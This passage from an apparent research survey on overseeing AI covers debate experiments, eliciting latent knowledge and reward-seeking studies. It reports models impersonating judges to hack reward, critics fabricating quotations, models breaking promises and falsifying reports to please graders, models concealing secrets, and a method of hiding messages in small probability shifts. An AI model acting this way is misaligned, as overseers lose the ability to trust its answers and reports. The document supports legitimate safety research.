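Chess is also much easier to oversee than the SmartVault. Both players see the whole board, so nothing is hidden, and anyone who doubts a move can play the position out many times. Schut and colleagues could mark every answer against AlphaZero's solutions. In the SmartVault, the overseer wants an explanation because nobody can mark the model's answer about the diamond.

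### Looking for a known theory

Explaining a model might take little work if its predictions came from a short theory, such as Newton's law of gravity. Vafa and colleagues designed a test for this. They take a model that already predicts well, train it further on small sets of invented questions whose answers depend only on the true state of the system, and then look at how it answers new questions. If the model relies on the true state, it should usually give the same answer for two histories that lead to the same state.

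The transformer trained on simulated orbits did badly on this test, although its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Vafa and colleagues recovered five nonsensical laws of gravity from its estimates, and in three of them the force did not depend on distance. The same method recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that received the true masses, speeds and positions, so it can find the theory when a model uses it.

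They found something similar with Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. Networks trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move at least about 90% of the time. When the researchers trained one of these networks further to draw the board, it often put discs of the wrong colour on some squares, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. The network seemed to track just enough of the board to predict legal next moves.

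This result supports the pessimists in one way, because an explanation of a model that relies on thousands of rules of thumb could be nearly as long as the model. But it also weakens their assumption that a good predictor has learned the facts that overseers want. A real diamond and a perfect fake are like two Othello boards with the same legal moves, and a model that only has to predict the next frame of video may not distinguish them.

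A later experiment is more encouraging for the defenders. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier orbit model had not learned an accurate map of positions, which made it hard for the model to compute distances, let alone forces. They searched their own model for the force with a linear probe, which estimates a quantity from a weighted sum of activations. When the model was given only the two most recent positions, the probe accounted for 99.9% of the variation in force. When the model was given 100 positions, the probe accounted for about 90%, but a probe for the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse reached 99.8%.

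Finding these quantities took far less effort than training the model. The model that fitted ellipses also made better long-range predictions, because small errors in the data affected it less. People could still understand this more accurate model, but through Kepler's theory instead of Newton's. An overseer who looked only for forces would have thought it much more opaque than it was.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires researchers to know what to look for. They could test for forces and ellipses because astronomers worked out both in the seventeenth century. In Christiano's case, the model has found something that people have not, and the dispute is over how much effort it would take to find the right concept. One planet orbiting one sun is also far simpler than a building full of machinery, so the fact that these probes took little effort is weak evidence of how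 the effort would grow for more complex systems.

### Proofs that a computer can check

The mathematics that AI systems produced in the autumn of 2026 shows that a proof can be easy to check but hard to understand. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model (Retraction Watch, October 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). About 45% of them, or roughly 325, came with code for checking the proof by computer (Xena Project, November 2026, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*).

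Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. It breaks a proof into steps, each of which must follow from earlier steps, definitions or axioms by one of a few fixed rules, and a small program checks every step. A proof with a million steps is therefore as reliable as one with ten, and nobody has to know how the AI found it. People only need to trust the checking program and make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts a day later because of a sign error, which is a kind of mistake this process is good at catching.

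Even after a proof has been checked, mathematicians may have little idea why the theorem is true. The organisers of STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, say in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. They now require a video in which an author explains the work, which would be unnecessary if producing a proof also produced an explanation.

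This is partly encouraging for an overseer, because someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can rely on the checker and leave understanding for later, even if understanding takes a hundred times as much effort. The defenders of debate could therefore be right about checking even if the pessimists are right about explanation.

A claim about the physical world is harder to check this way because its premises come from measurement. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from statements about the SmartVault's doors, motors and cameras, but not that the wiring matches the diagram, that no thief has replaced a lock, or that the statements cover everything that matters. Someone would also have to define "the diamond is in the vault" precisely enough for a computer, including whether it is still true if the diamond is cut in half. Even with perfect premises, deriving a prediction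 from physics can take far too many steps to carry out, as it does for most proteins.

One could try to prove something about the predictor instead, since its weights are known exactly. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* considers guarantees of this kind unworkable for large networks in the long term, which is why the center works on estimates instead. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, prove that such estimates can be cheap for simple networks with random weights. If each layer has $n$ units and the permitted error is small enough, the time needed to reach an average squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$ grows as

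$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2} \quad \text{instead of} \quad \frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for running the network on random inputs. The advantage therefore increases with the width of the network, at least when the number of layers stays fixed. This is the kind of trend that the defenders need, though so far only for untrained networks.

Wu and colleagues hope to use such methods where people can specify the inputs and the measure of success exactly, as in board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments. A simulated vault would qualify, but a result about the simulation would apply to the real building only as far as the two match, which someone has to check by taking measurements. A laboratory can do this for a protein because the protein has no influence over the instruments, whereas a plan for the SmartVault may include commands that change what its cameras record.

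## Can judges tell a sound argument from one with a hidden flaw?

Debate requires the judge to recognise a sound argument despite knowing less than the debaters, though nobody has to explain the whole model. Researchers first tested this with people in every role, and the results made Barnes and Christiano doubt both debate and amplification.

### The physics debates

In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues ran debates at OpenAI on questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One question asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The debaters were researchers and paid contractors. In each debate, one honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

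The early free-form debates did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them and drew attention away from the weak parts of their arguments. The team therefore imposed a structure. In each round, both debaters supported their positions with two to four short claims and objected to each other's claims. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and the last round decided the debate.

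The structure was meant to stop this evasion, but such short claims could still easily be vague. In a problem about an iceberg containing air, a dishonest debater argued that the iceberg's "displacement" rises when the air escapes, so the tub overflows. The ice alone does displace more water afterwards, but the ice and air together do not, and the debater switched between these two meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked. The team responded by adding cross-examination, which lets a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent. Since people can't be copied, in one version a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead. This seemed to help in practice.

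Many online workers had seemed inattentive, so Barnes and Christiano also chose their judges more carefully, accepting only people who answered five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

None of these changes solved the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can locate the flaw. In a problem about a ball on a string, the dishonest debater supported a wrong answer with a tree of subclaims. The honest debater knew the answer was wrong but, as one reader noticed, gave the probabilities of someone who knew nothing else and doubted every part equally. At each early branch it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it short of checking every subclaim. As far as they could tell, someone could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied.

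Honest arguments were also hard to accept. Two honest argument trees had about 30 subclaims each, with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters' largest disagreement about a bottom-level subclaim was whether its probability was roughly 100% or 96%. Such small differences matter in a long argument. If 30 independent claims must all be true and each has a 96% chance, the conclusion has only a 29% chance. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a subclaim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

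Amplification has the same weakness, because a person may split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer. Barnes explained that one can't always tell such a tree of subquestions from a good one without expanding the whole tree. Barnes and Christiano also noticed that experts are often justifiably 90% confident in a claim but unable to write an argument that would make a layperson equally confident. The experts may trust a concept because it has worked for them many times, and Barnes expected debate to handle that kind of knowledge badly.

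The researchers had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. The debates therefore show that skilled people can build such arguments, but not how often other experts would miss the flaws.

### Training a prover and an estimator

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to overcome this problem. The opponent, called the estimator, states probabilities instead of finding the flaw. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to debate this way on questions that tested understanding of long passages. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a small Llama model with a billion weights, and a much stronger commercial model judged the last subclaim of each debate.

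After every batch of debates, Guan and Hou trained the estimator to reduce

$$(y - p)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability it gave to a subclaim, and $y$ is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. They updated the prover after every fifth batch, rewarding it for exposing errors in the estimator's probabilities and for reaching correct answers.

Neither model learned much in up to 100 rounds of training. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative while its behaviour hardly changed. In a debate from a version with three billion weights, the subclaims were mostly unrelated to the original claim, and the estimator's answers were all close to 50% even though it had the passage. A version with eight billion weights took four days to train and showed no clear improvement.

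Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient descent can learn from them. The worry is reasonable because the theory shows only that a good estimator exists. But models that cannot write relevant subclaims are a poor test of it, and Guan and Hou say their results do not refute the protocol. They also did not plant any hidden flaws, so their experiment did not test the protocol on the problem it was meant to solve.

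### What a critic adds

Other experiments use simpler debates and more capable models. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an early success with people, in which researchers hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about a story the judges could not see. The judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy.

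According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between language models also helped when the judge could not see the evidence, while Kenton and colleagues found weak gains or none that year when the judge could see everything. Part of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting text that the judge lacked. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training models to win debates could make judges more accurate.

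Elasky and colleagues studied judges that can see the problem and the proposed answer. A strong model proposes a solution, the same model acts as a critic and decides whether to agree, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must find the rule behind a few coloured grids. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) added mathematics. Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight combinations of models and subject. The table gives the judge's score in those five. The score is the average of how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything does badly.

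| Subject and debater | Answer only | Adviser | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-120B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |

The large gains on puzzles and code came mostly from judges rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have approved. In the last row, however, debate looks good only because the adviser it is compared with misled the judge. The judge did just as well after seeing the answer alone as after seeing the debate.

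A single critique also helped these judges about as much as a full debate did. The later rounds added almost nothing, even though the theory of debate depends on them to narrow the dispute.

In the original experiments, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked the critic's points. Judges in the unsuccessful pairings tended to summarise the critique instead. Even a judge that benefited from debate could follow its critic too closely. When Qwen3.5-122B was the critic on code, the judge's recall, roughly the share of answers it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this gap arises because critics make mistakes on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge often accepted the critic's conclusions without checking them, and a judge that does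 this will miss any flaw the critic misses.

One reader objected that a critic who may agree is not really an opponent, and that the setup is closer to a grader with extra help. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a more adversarial version in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model to solve competition mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions. A weaker model judged each solution, and the critic received whatever share of the reward the solver lost.

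Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated it. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

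The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. It won almost every debate by writing at length unless the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. A rebuttal from the solver partly compensated for the weaker judge, which suggests that later rounds can help when the judge cannot solve the problem alone. In their own account of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that it is acceptable for the critic to lie as long as the solver's first answer improves, because engineers discard everything else after training. But they worry that a word limit could also stop the critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

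In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train the critic alone. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Convincing the judge of the right verdict was much harder, and the critic made slow progress when rewarded for it. The problems were mathematical, so the critic could point to a faulty line. A debater who knows from patterns in video that the SmartVault's case will come loose may have nothing similar to point to.

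### People with beliefs of their own

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can overcome what a judge already believes. They collected 507 human judgments about ten little-known developments in science and technology. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

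Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Debate therefore corrected some mistaken beliefs, but accuracy ended only 7.6 points above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy reached 65.3% when the researchers combined the answers of each group's members and gave more weight to confident ones. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not help.

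Models were less consistent judges. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate, and when they gave it a true belief, its accuracy rose slightly. Debate seems to have reinforced whichever belief it started with. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, improved from 3.5% to 20.2% when it started with a false belief.

An overseer's strongest prior belief may be that the AI is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The participants saw GPT-4's answer, knew that it was usually correct, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time and the participants 74%, or 73% when GPT-4 also suggested what to investigate, so they would have done about as well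 by accepting its answers.

Participants' own research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. One participant found nothing that specifically disputed the answer and concluded that the AI must be correct. A debate judge reasons similarly when an opponent fails to find a flaw. The inference is stronger in debate because the opponent is skilled and has an incentive to win, but it still fails with an obfuscated argument, because the argument can have a flaw that the opponent doesn't find. Recchia and colleagues did not test debate in this experiment, and they caution that stronger methods might reduce the bias.

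### Mistakes in the checks themselves

Breaking an argument into small steps makes each step easier to judge but gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdicts were unreliable.

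Zhang and colleagues analyse this tradeoff using the example of an organiser who checks a conference schedule for conflicts. Suppose the schedule must meet ten requirements, and the organiser checks one at random each time and rejects the schedule as soon as a check finds a conflict. The organiser never overlooks a conflict but wrongly sees a conflict in 1% of checks. The table compares a schedule that breaks one requirement with a schedule that breaks none.

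| Checks | Bad schedule accepted | Good schedule accepted |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 32% | 90% |
| 20 | 10% | 82% |
| 40 | 1% | 67% |

More checks protect against bad schedules but also reject more good ones. People also get tired, so their error rate might rise as the number of checks grows. Zhang and colleagues prove that many small checks can be better than one large check if each small check is sufficiently easier. But for a claim about vibrations in the SmartVault, a smaller question might be no easier than the original one.

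### True statements with another purpose

A judge can reach the correct verdict and still form a misleading impression. Suppose two plans would both keep the diamond safe, and a debater truthfully defends one of them. The debater could choose true facts that also make the judge trust a particular lock supplier, and the opponent could not win by calling those facts false.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse a mathematical version of this problem. They use doubly-efficient debate, in which one debater predicts human judgments and the other may challenge any prediction. Because human answers vary, the judge must tolerate small errors in the stated probabilities. In their version, the judge rejects a disputed probability only if it differs from the judge's own estimate by at least about

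$$\frac{1}{600K}$$

where $K$ measures how strongly the final answer depends on small errors. If $K$ is 1, the debater can safely shift a probability by a tenth of a percentage point.

Such a shift can carry a message when repeated, even if each instance looks harmless. Suppose people would answer yes to each of a million questions half the time. A debater could shift the rate to 50.1% to signal one thing or 49.9% to signal another, producing about 501,000 or 499,000 yeses. Chance usually moves the total by only about 500, so someone who counted the yeses could probably read the message.

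Holland and colleagues show that the information a transcript reveals can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while the debater still wins. They propose letting the opponent look for small errors that persist over many rounds, which limits this strategy but requires more work from the judge. They do not measure how much selective evidence would sway a real person.

### Debating an opaque predictor

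In each experiment with human or model judges, somebody could in principle have settled the question without relying on the debaters.

| Experiment | What could settle the answer |
|---|---|
| Barnes and Christiano | A physics book, or a tub of water and some ice |
| Guan and Hou | The passage |
| Elasky and colleagues | Tests of the program, the puzzle's solution or a mathematical calculation |
| Kenton and colleagues | A mathematical calculation |
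| Carro and colleagues | Published facts about the topic |
| Recchia and colleagues | Legal and medical texts, or a Lojban reference book |

In these experiments, the reasons for the right answer existed in a form that people could read or work out, but the judges often lacked the time or skill to do so. This makes the experiments useful tests of oversight, though they did not test the case of an opaque world model.

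Researchers could test it with a simulated vault. They would train a predictor on the simulated camera footage and keep the simulator's record of where the diamond is, using it to set up the experiment and score the results but never showing it to the judge. The experiment could run as follows:

1. The researchers use the record to check that the predictor represents the diamond's location, and drop the cases where it does not. Otherwise a bad result might only mean that the predictor had nothing to tell.
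2. They give two debaters access to the predictor and tell both whether the diamond will be there. One argues for the truth and the other against it. The judge can see the predicted video and the wiring diagram and request a few measurements, but cannot run the simulator.
3. In half the cases, the diamond disappears through a mechanism that people can follow, such as a mechanical arm. In the other half, it disappears because of hundreds of weak regularities in how the building vibrates, which show up only across the whole body of footage.
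4. Each half includes equally many cases where the diamond stays in place, and some dishonest debaters practise building arguments with hidden flaws.
5. The researchers compare debate with a single adviser and with no help, and record separately how often judges accept true claims and reject false ones.

With 400 independent judgments of each kind, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. If judges did well when an arm took the diamond but could only guess about the vibrations, the result would support Christiano's view. If they did nearly as well with the vibrations, debaters would have found a way to make learned patterns checkable, and the transcripts would show how.

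## Do models answer truthfully about what the overseer cannot see?

A judge would have much less to settle if the model told the truth about hidden facts. Training can reward truthful answers only where somebody can check them. If that truthfulness carries over to questions nobody can check, overseers can rely on the model's answers there and no longer have to choose between trusting it blindly and doing without it. They still face that choice if the model has instead learned to give whatever answer its grader (the person or program that scores it) will score highly.

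A false answer can have two causes. The SmartVault's model might represent the swap but still output that the diamond is safe, and a better way of questioning it could then elicit the truth. If the model never represented the swap, no way of questioning it will help. An experiment that only counts wrong answers cannot distinguish the two cases.

### The tests of 2023

Three projects in 2023 set up overseers who lacked facts that the researchers had. The one closest to the SmartVault was *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues. Each example in its four datasets pairs a text with several measurements of whether some event took place. When every measurement is positive, the event may have happened, or something may have tampered with the measurements, and the overseer has no labels to distinguish these cases. The best techniques beat simple baselines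 on most of the datasets but fell short of the highest possible performance.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They then trained a linear probe on the models' activations for questions without Bob and applied it to questions with Bob, where the overseer could not see the right answers. The probe recovered 89% of the gap between the models' truthful and untruthful answers, measured by how well it ranked true statements above false ones. It recovered 75% on questions harder than those used to train it.

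*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, put a small model in the overseer's place. The small model labelled examples, often wrongly, and a much larger model learned from those labels without seeing the true ones. The researchers then calculated

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

where the ceiling is the score of the same large model trained on true labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 84%, the student has recovered 80% of the gap. With GPT-4 as the student and a teacher about as capable as GPT-2, ordinary training recovered about a quarter of the gap on a typical language task. An extra term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers raised this to nearly 80%. When the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, students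 usually recovered only about 10%.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the student sometimes corrects its teacher because, if the student already has a clear concept of what the task is about, the true answer is a simpler pattern to learn than the teacher's scattered mistakes. In the OpenAI experiments, training the student on unlabelled material from the task first did help it recover more. But some mistakes also follow a simple pattern. A teacher fooled by every perfect fake labels them all "safe", and "safe if it looks safe" is at least as easy to learn as the truth.

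### Answers without labels

One response to unreliable labels is to use none. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label a whole set of examples by looking for labels that fit together. Their search tries to maximise

$$\alpha \sum_i \log \Pr(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) \;-\; I$$

Here $y_i$ is the label for example $x_i$, $I$ counts logical contradictions among the labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts with a few random labels, adds or changes one at a time, and mostly keeps the changes that raise the score. The model then trains on the resulting labels.

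This method did as well as training on correct labels at checking mathematical solutions, spotting common misconceptions and judging how helpful a reply is. It also worked on a task that people do badly. When judging from blog posts whether the writer was a man or a woman, people were right about 60% of the time and the model about 80%. The method failed when the researchers invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing in the model made that the natural way to sort poems.

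These results are strong for concepts that are already natural to a language model, but they are less reassuring about a convincing fake. "What a viewer would believe" is also a natural concept, and labels based on it would predict one another well and never contradict one another. The search cannot determine whether people wanted these labels or the true ones.

### Reading what a model will not say

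Researchers can also look for the answer in the model's internal states. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a police technique for testing whether a suspect knows the details of a crime. The examiner shows the suspect several possible details and watches for a stronger response to the real one. In the adapted test, a researcher gives the model a question with candidate answers and uses its activations to identify which candidate it represents as correct. The test doesn't require a set of statements known to be true or an honest model for comparison.

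Across eight models from five families, it found the recognised answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Items the models did not know scored between 0.28 and 0.40. This comparison is the most useful part for an overseer because it helps distinguish a model that is hiding an answer from one that has none. Recognition stayed high when a model concealed something it knew, but fell to the level of questions it had never been able to answer when a procedure meant to make it forget had removed the knowledge.

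The method requires the true answer to be among the candidates, which is easy to arrange for a quiz. In the SmartVault, somebody would have to think of "the arm will swap the diamond for glass" before the method could detect that the model recognised it, although the candidates "safe" and "not safe" might be enough to reject a plan.

Methods that see only a model's text can sometimes uncover a secret better than methods that read its internal states. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but, when asked, denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers compared how well both kinds of method helped an auditor guess the secret. The most effective were text-only methods in which the researchers wrote the opening words of a reply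 and let the model continue. A model trained to deny something may have learned little more than how to begin a denial, so this success may not extend to a model that learned, over a long period of training, to mislead people.

### Telling the model who is judging

Harris and colleagues try to change how the model generalises. During training, they attach to each example a description of the judge who scored it, including the judge's weaknesses. At deployment, they describe a better judge than any in the training data. They hope the model will infer what such a judge would want.

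They tried this on two small tasks. In one, a Llama model with eight billion weights learned to write about politics from articles that all leaned progressive or conservative. Each article was labelled with its slant, and at test time the label was "UNBIASED". In the other, a Qwen model with seven billion weights judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right, and the reward sometimes favoured agreeing with a wrong answer. The control in the third row of the table used the same labels in random order.

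| Training | Even-handed on politics | Wrongly agreed about sums | Accuracy on sums |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 82.0% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No labels | 49.8% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 64.8% | 21.6% | 73.8% |

On politics, the labels reversed a little under half of the damage done by the slanted articles. Harris and colleagues treat these figures as a rough guide because the AI model that did the scoring came from the same family as the one that wrote the training articles. On addition, the model learned to follow the labels in six of the nine training runs and stayed as agreeable as before in the other three. If it wrongly agreed at about the untrained rate in those three, the overall average implies a rate of around 9% across the other six.

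The reward for addition shows what the labels contributed. When the user's sum is wrong, the model earns 1 for saying so and $s$ for agreeing, where $s$ is between 0.5 and 1.5 in training. If $s$ is spread evenly over that range, agreeing also earns 1 on average, so a model that cannot see $s$ scores just as well by approving everything as by checking the sum. The label indicates roughly what $s$ is, so the model can learn that honesty earns more reward when $s$ is low and then extend this to a judge with $s$ near zero, which never occurred in training.

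This works because some of the training judges rewarded the truth over agreement. No available judge can do that for a perfect fake, so the model would have to extrapolate from cases where people can see what happened to cases where nobody can. Harris and colleagues present the method as a response to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, but the overseer can check a one-digit sum. A test with a fact that every training judge gets wrong would be more informative.

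### Why perfect feedback leaves a choice

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that developers cannot guarantee honesty by asking only questions whose answers are certain and marking every answer correctly. They represent the world as a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. The developers can see some of the variables, and the rest are latent, meaning hidden from them. The reward can depend only on the visible variables.

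Their example is a weather reporter, an AI that reads measurements of temperature, rain and wind and answers questions about them. No instrument records sunshine, so no reward can depend directly on whether the sun was out, even though sunshine affects the readings and a good model could often infer it. Suppose the wind gauge jams at zero and the AI finds out. If the developers check its answers against another station, it does best by estimating the wind from its other readings. If they have only the jammed gauge, they will mark "no wind" as correct.

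The proof compares an honest agent with one that reports whatever the evaluation would mark as true. The two behave identically as long as the evaluations are correct. The second agent can also adapt to every change in the world as well as the first, so they can't be distinguished by testing their ability either. Any training method that depends only on behaviour, and does not favour one capable agent over another, may therefore produce either one.

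The theorem rules out certainty that training will produce an honest agent, but it is compatible with a method that does so 99 times in 100. It also does not rule out methods that look inside the model, such as Dingeto's. Experiments are needed to find out how often real training produces honest agents.

### Models that side with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in a run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. A model that cares about its users acts the same as one that cares about its grader as long as the users and the grader want the same thing, so the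 researchers made the model believe that its users and its grader wanted different things.

They did this by training copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and meeting transcripts. One copy learned that the grader preferred a certain coding style and that users preferred the opposite. Another copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy uses the style, the measure is

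$$R(\text{grader wants it, users do not}) - R(\text{users want it, grader does not})$$

A positive result means the model follows the grader's preference. The two copies differ only in which party wants which style, so any general preference the model has for one style cancels out. The researchers repeated this with OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law in place of users, and with three choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks.

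The later versions sided with the grader more often, averaged over 14 coding tests. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. The researchers then ran a test about honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

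| What the model believed | Early version | Late version |
|---|---:|---:|
| The grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| **Difference** | **16 points** | **78 points** |

A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report, showed a similar pattern. In one transcript, which the researchers picked for its clarity, the late version reasoned that breaking the promise was "explicit deception" and broke it anyway, so ignorance does not explain that case.

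The late version was very honest when it predicted that honesty would earn reward. This is encouraging for facts a grader can check but worrying for off-screen facts, because a model with accurate information about its situation can also predict that the grader cannot tell whether those answers are true.

Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models whose loyalties they had set. The measure usually identified the right loyalty, though a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They then applied it to two models that the safety research group Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. On one choice of coding style, the shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

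The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. However, Mallen, Deeb and Greenblatt of Redwood Research concluded in November 2026 that several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, appear to cheat because cheating raises their score.

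An Anthropic experiment suggests that the habit can be confined to certain settings. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. The model cheated readily, but it behaved as well as the ordinary model on requests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. It misbehaved on those requests too when the prompt said that its answer would be graded and a grader was plainly visible. This result is reassuring for everyday conversation, but a reporter for the SmartVault would learn its whole job by answering questions for a grader, so it would always be in the setting where this model behaved worst.

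The newest models cheat less on tests of this kind. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security company Gray Swan caught OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheating in 0.8% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, while it caught several other companies' models in 10% or more. These figures include only the cheating Gray Swan could recognise.

### When training favours pleasing the grader

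Researchers have begun to predict which habits will spread. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics. If a share $\pi$ of a model's attempts show some behaviour, and those attempts score $g$ standard deviations above the others, then the behaviour's log-odds $L$ change at a rate of about

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

Here $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that depends on the training method. A behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts spreads about 25 times more slowly, on this scale, than one that appears in half of them. If $g$ is zero, nothing changes, which is the case for a direct translator and a human simulator while every label is correct. Once graders make mistakes that the human simulator reproduces, $g$ favours the simulator, and even a small advantage adds up over a long training run.

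Training can also spread a habit that is not itself rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used a simple simulation that rewarded only the quality of an action but linked an unrelated trait to quality. The trait became more common when it accompanied good actions, became rarer when it accompanied bad ones, and did not change when no action showed it. Thinking about the grader could spread this way if it tends to occur in successful attempts.

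Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training should favour reasoning about reward, and hypothesises that more varied training makes such reasoning more likely to emerge. In the model, reasoning about reward can start very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough.

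An example with invented numbers shows why this could happen. Suppose a training run has 10,000 attempts, split evenly among ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be rewarded in 1,000 attempts, while the general strategy of working out what the grader wants can be rewarded in all 10,000. With a thousand kinds of task, each special trick can be rewarded in only ten attempts, but the general strategy can still be rewarded in all 10,000.

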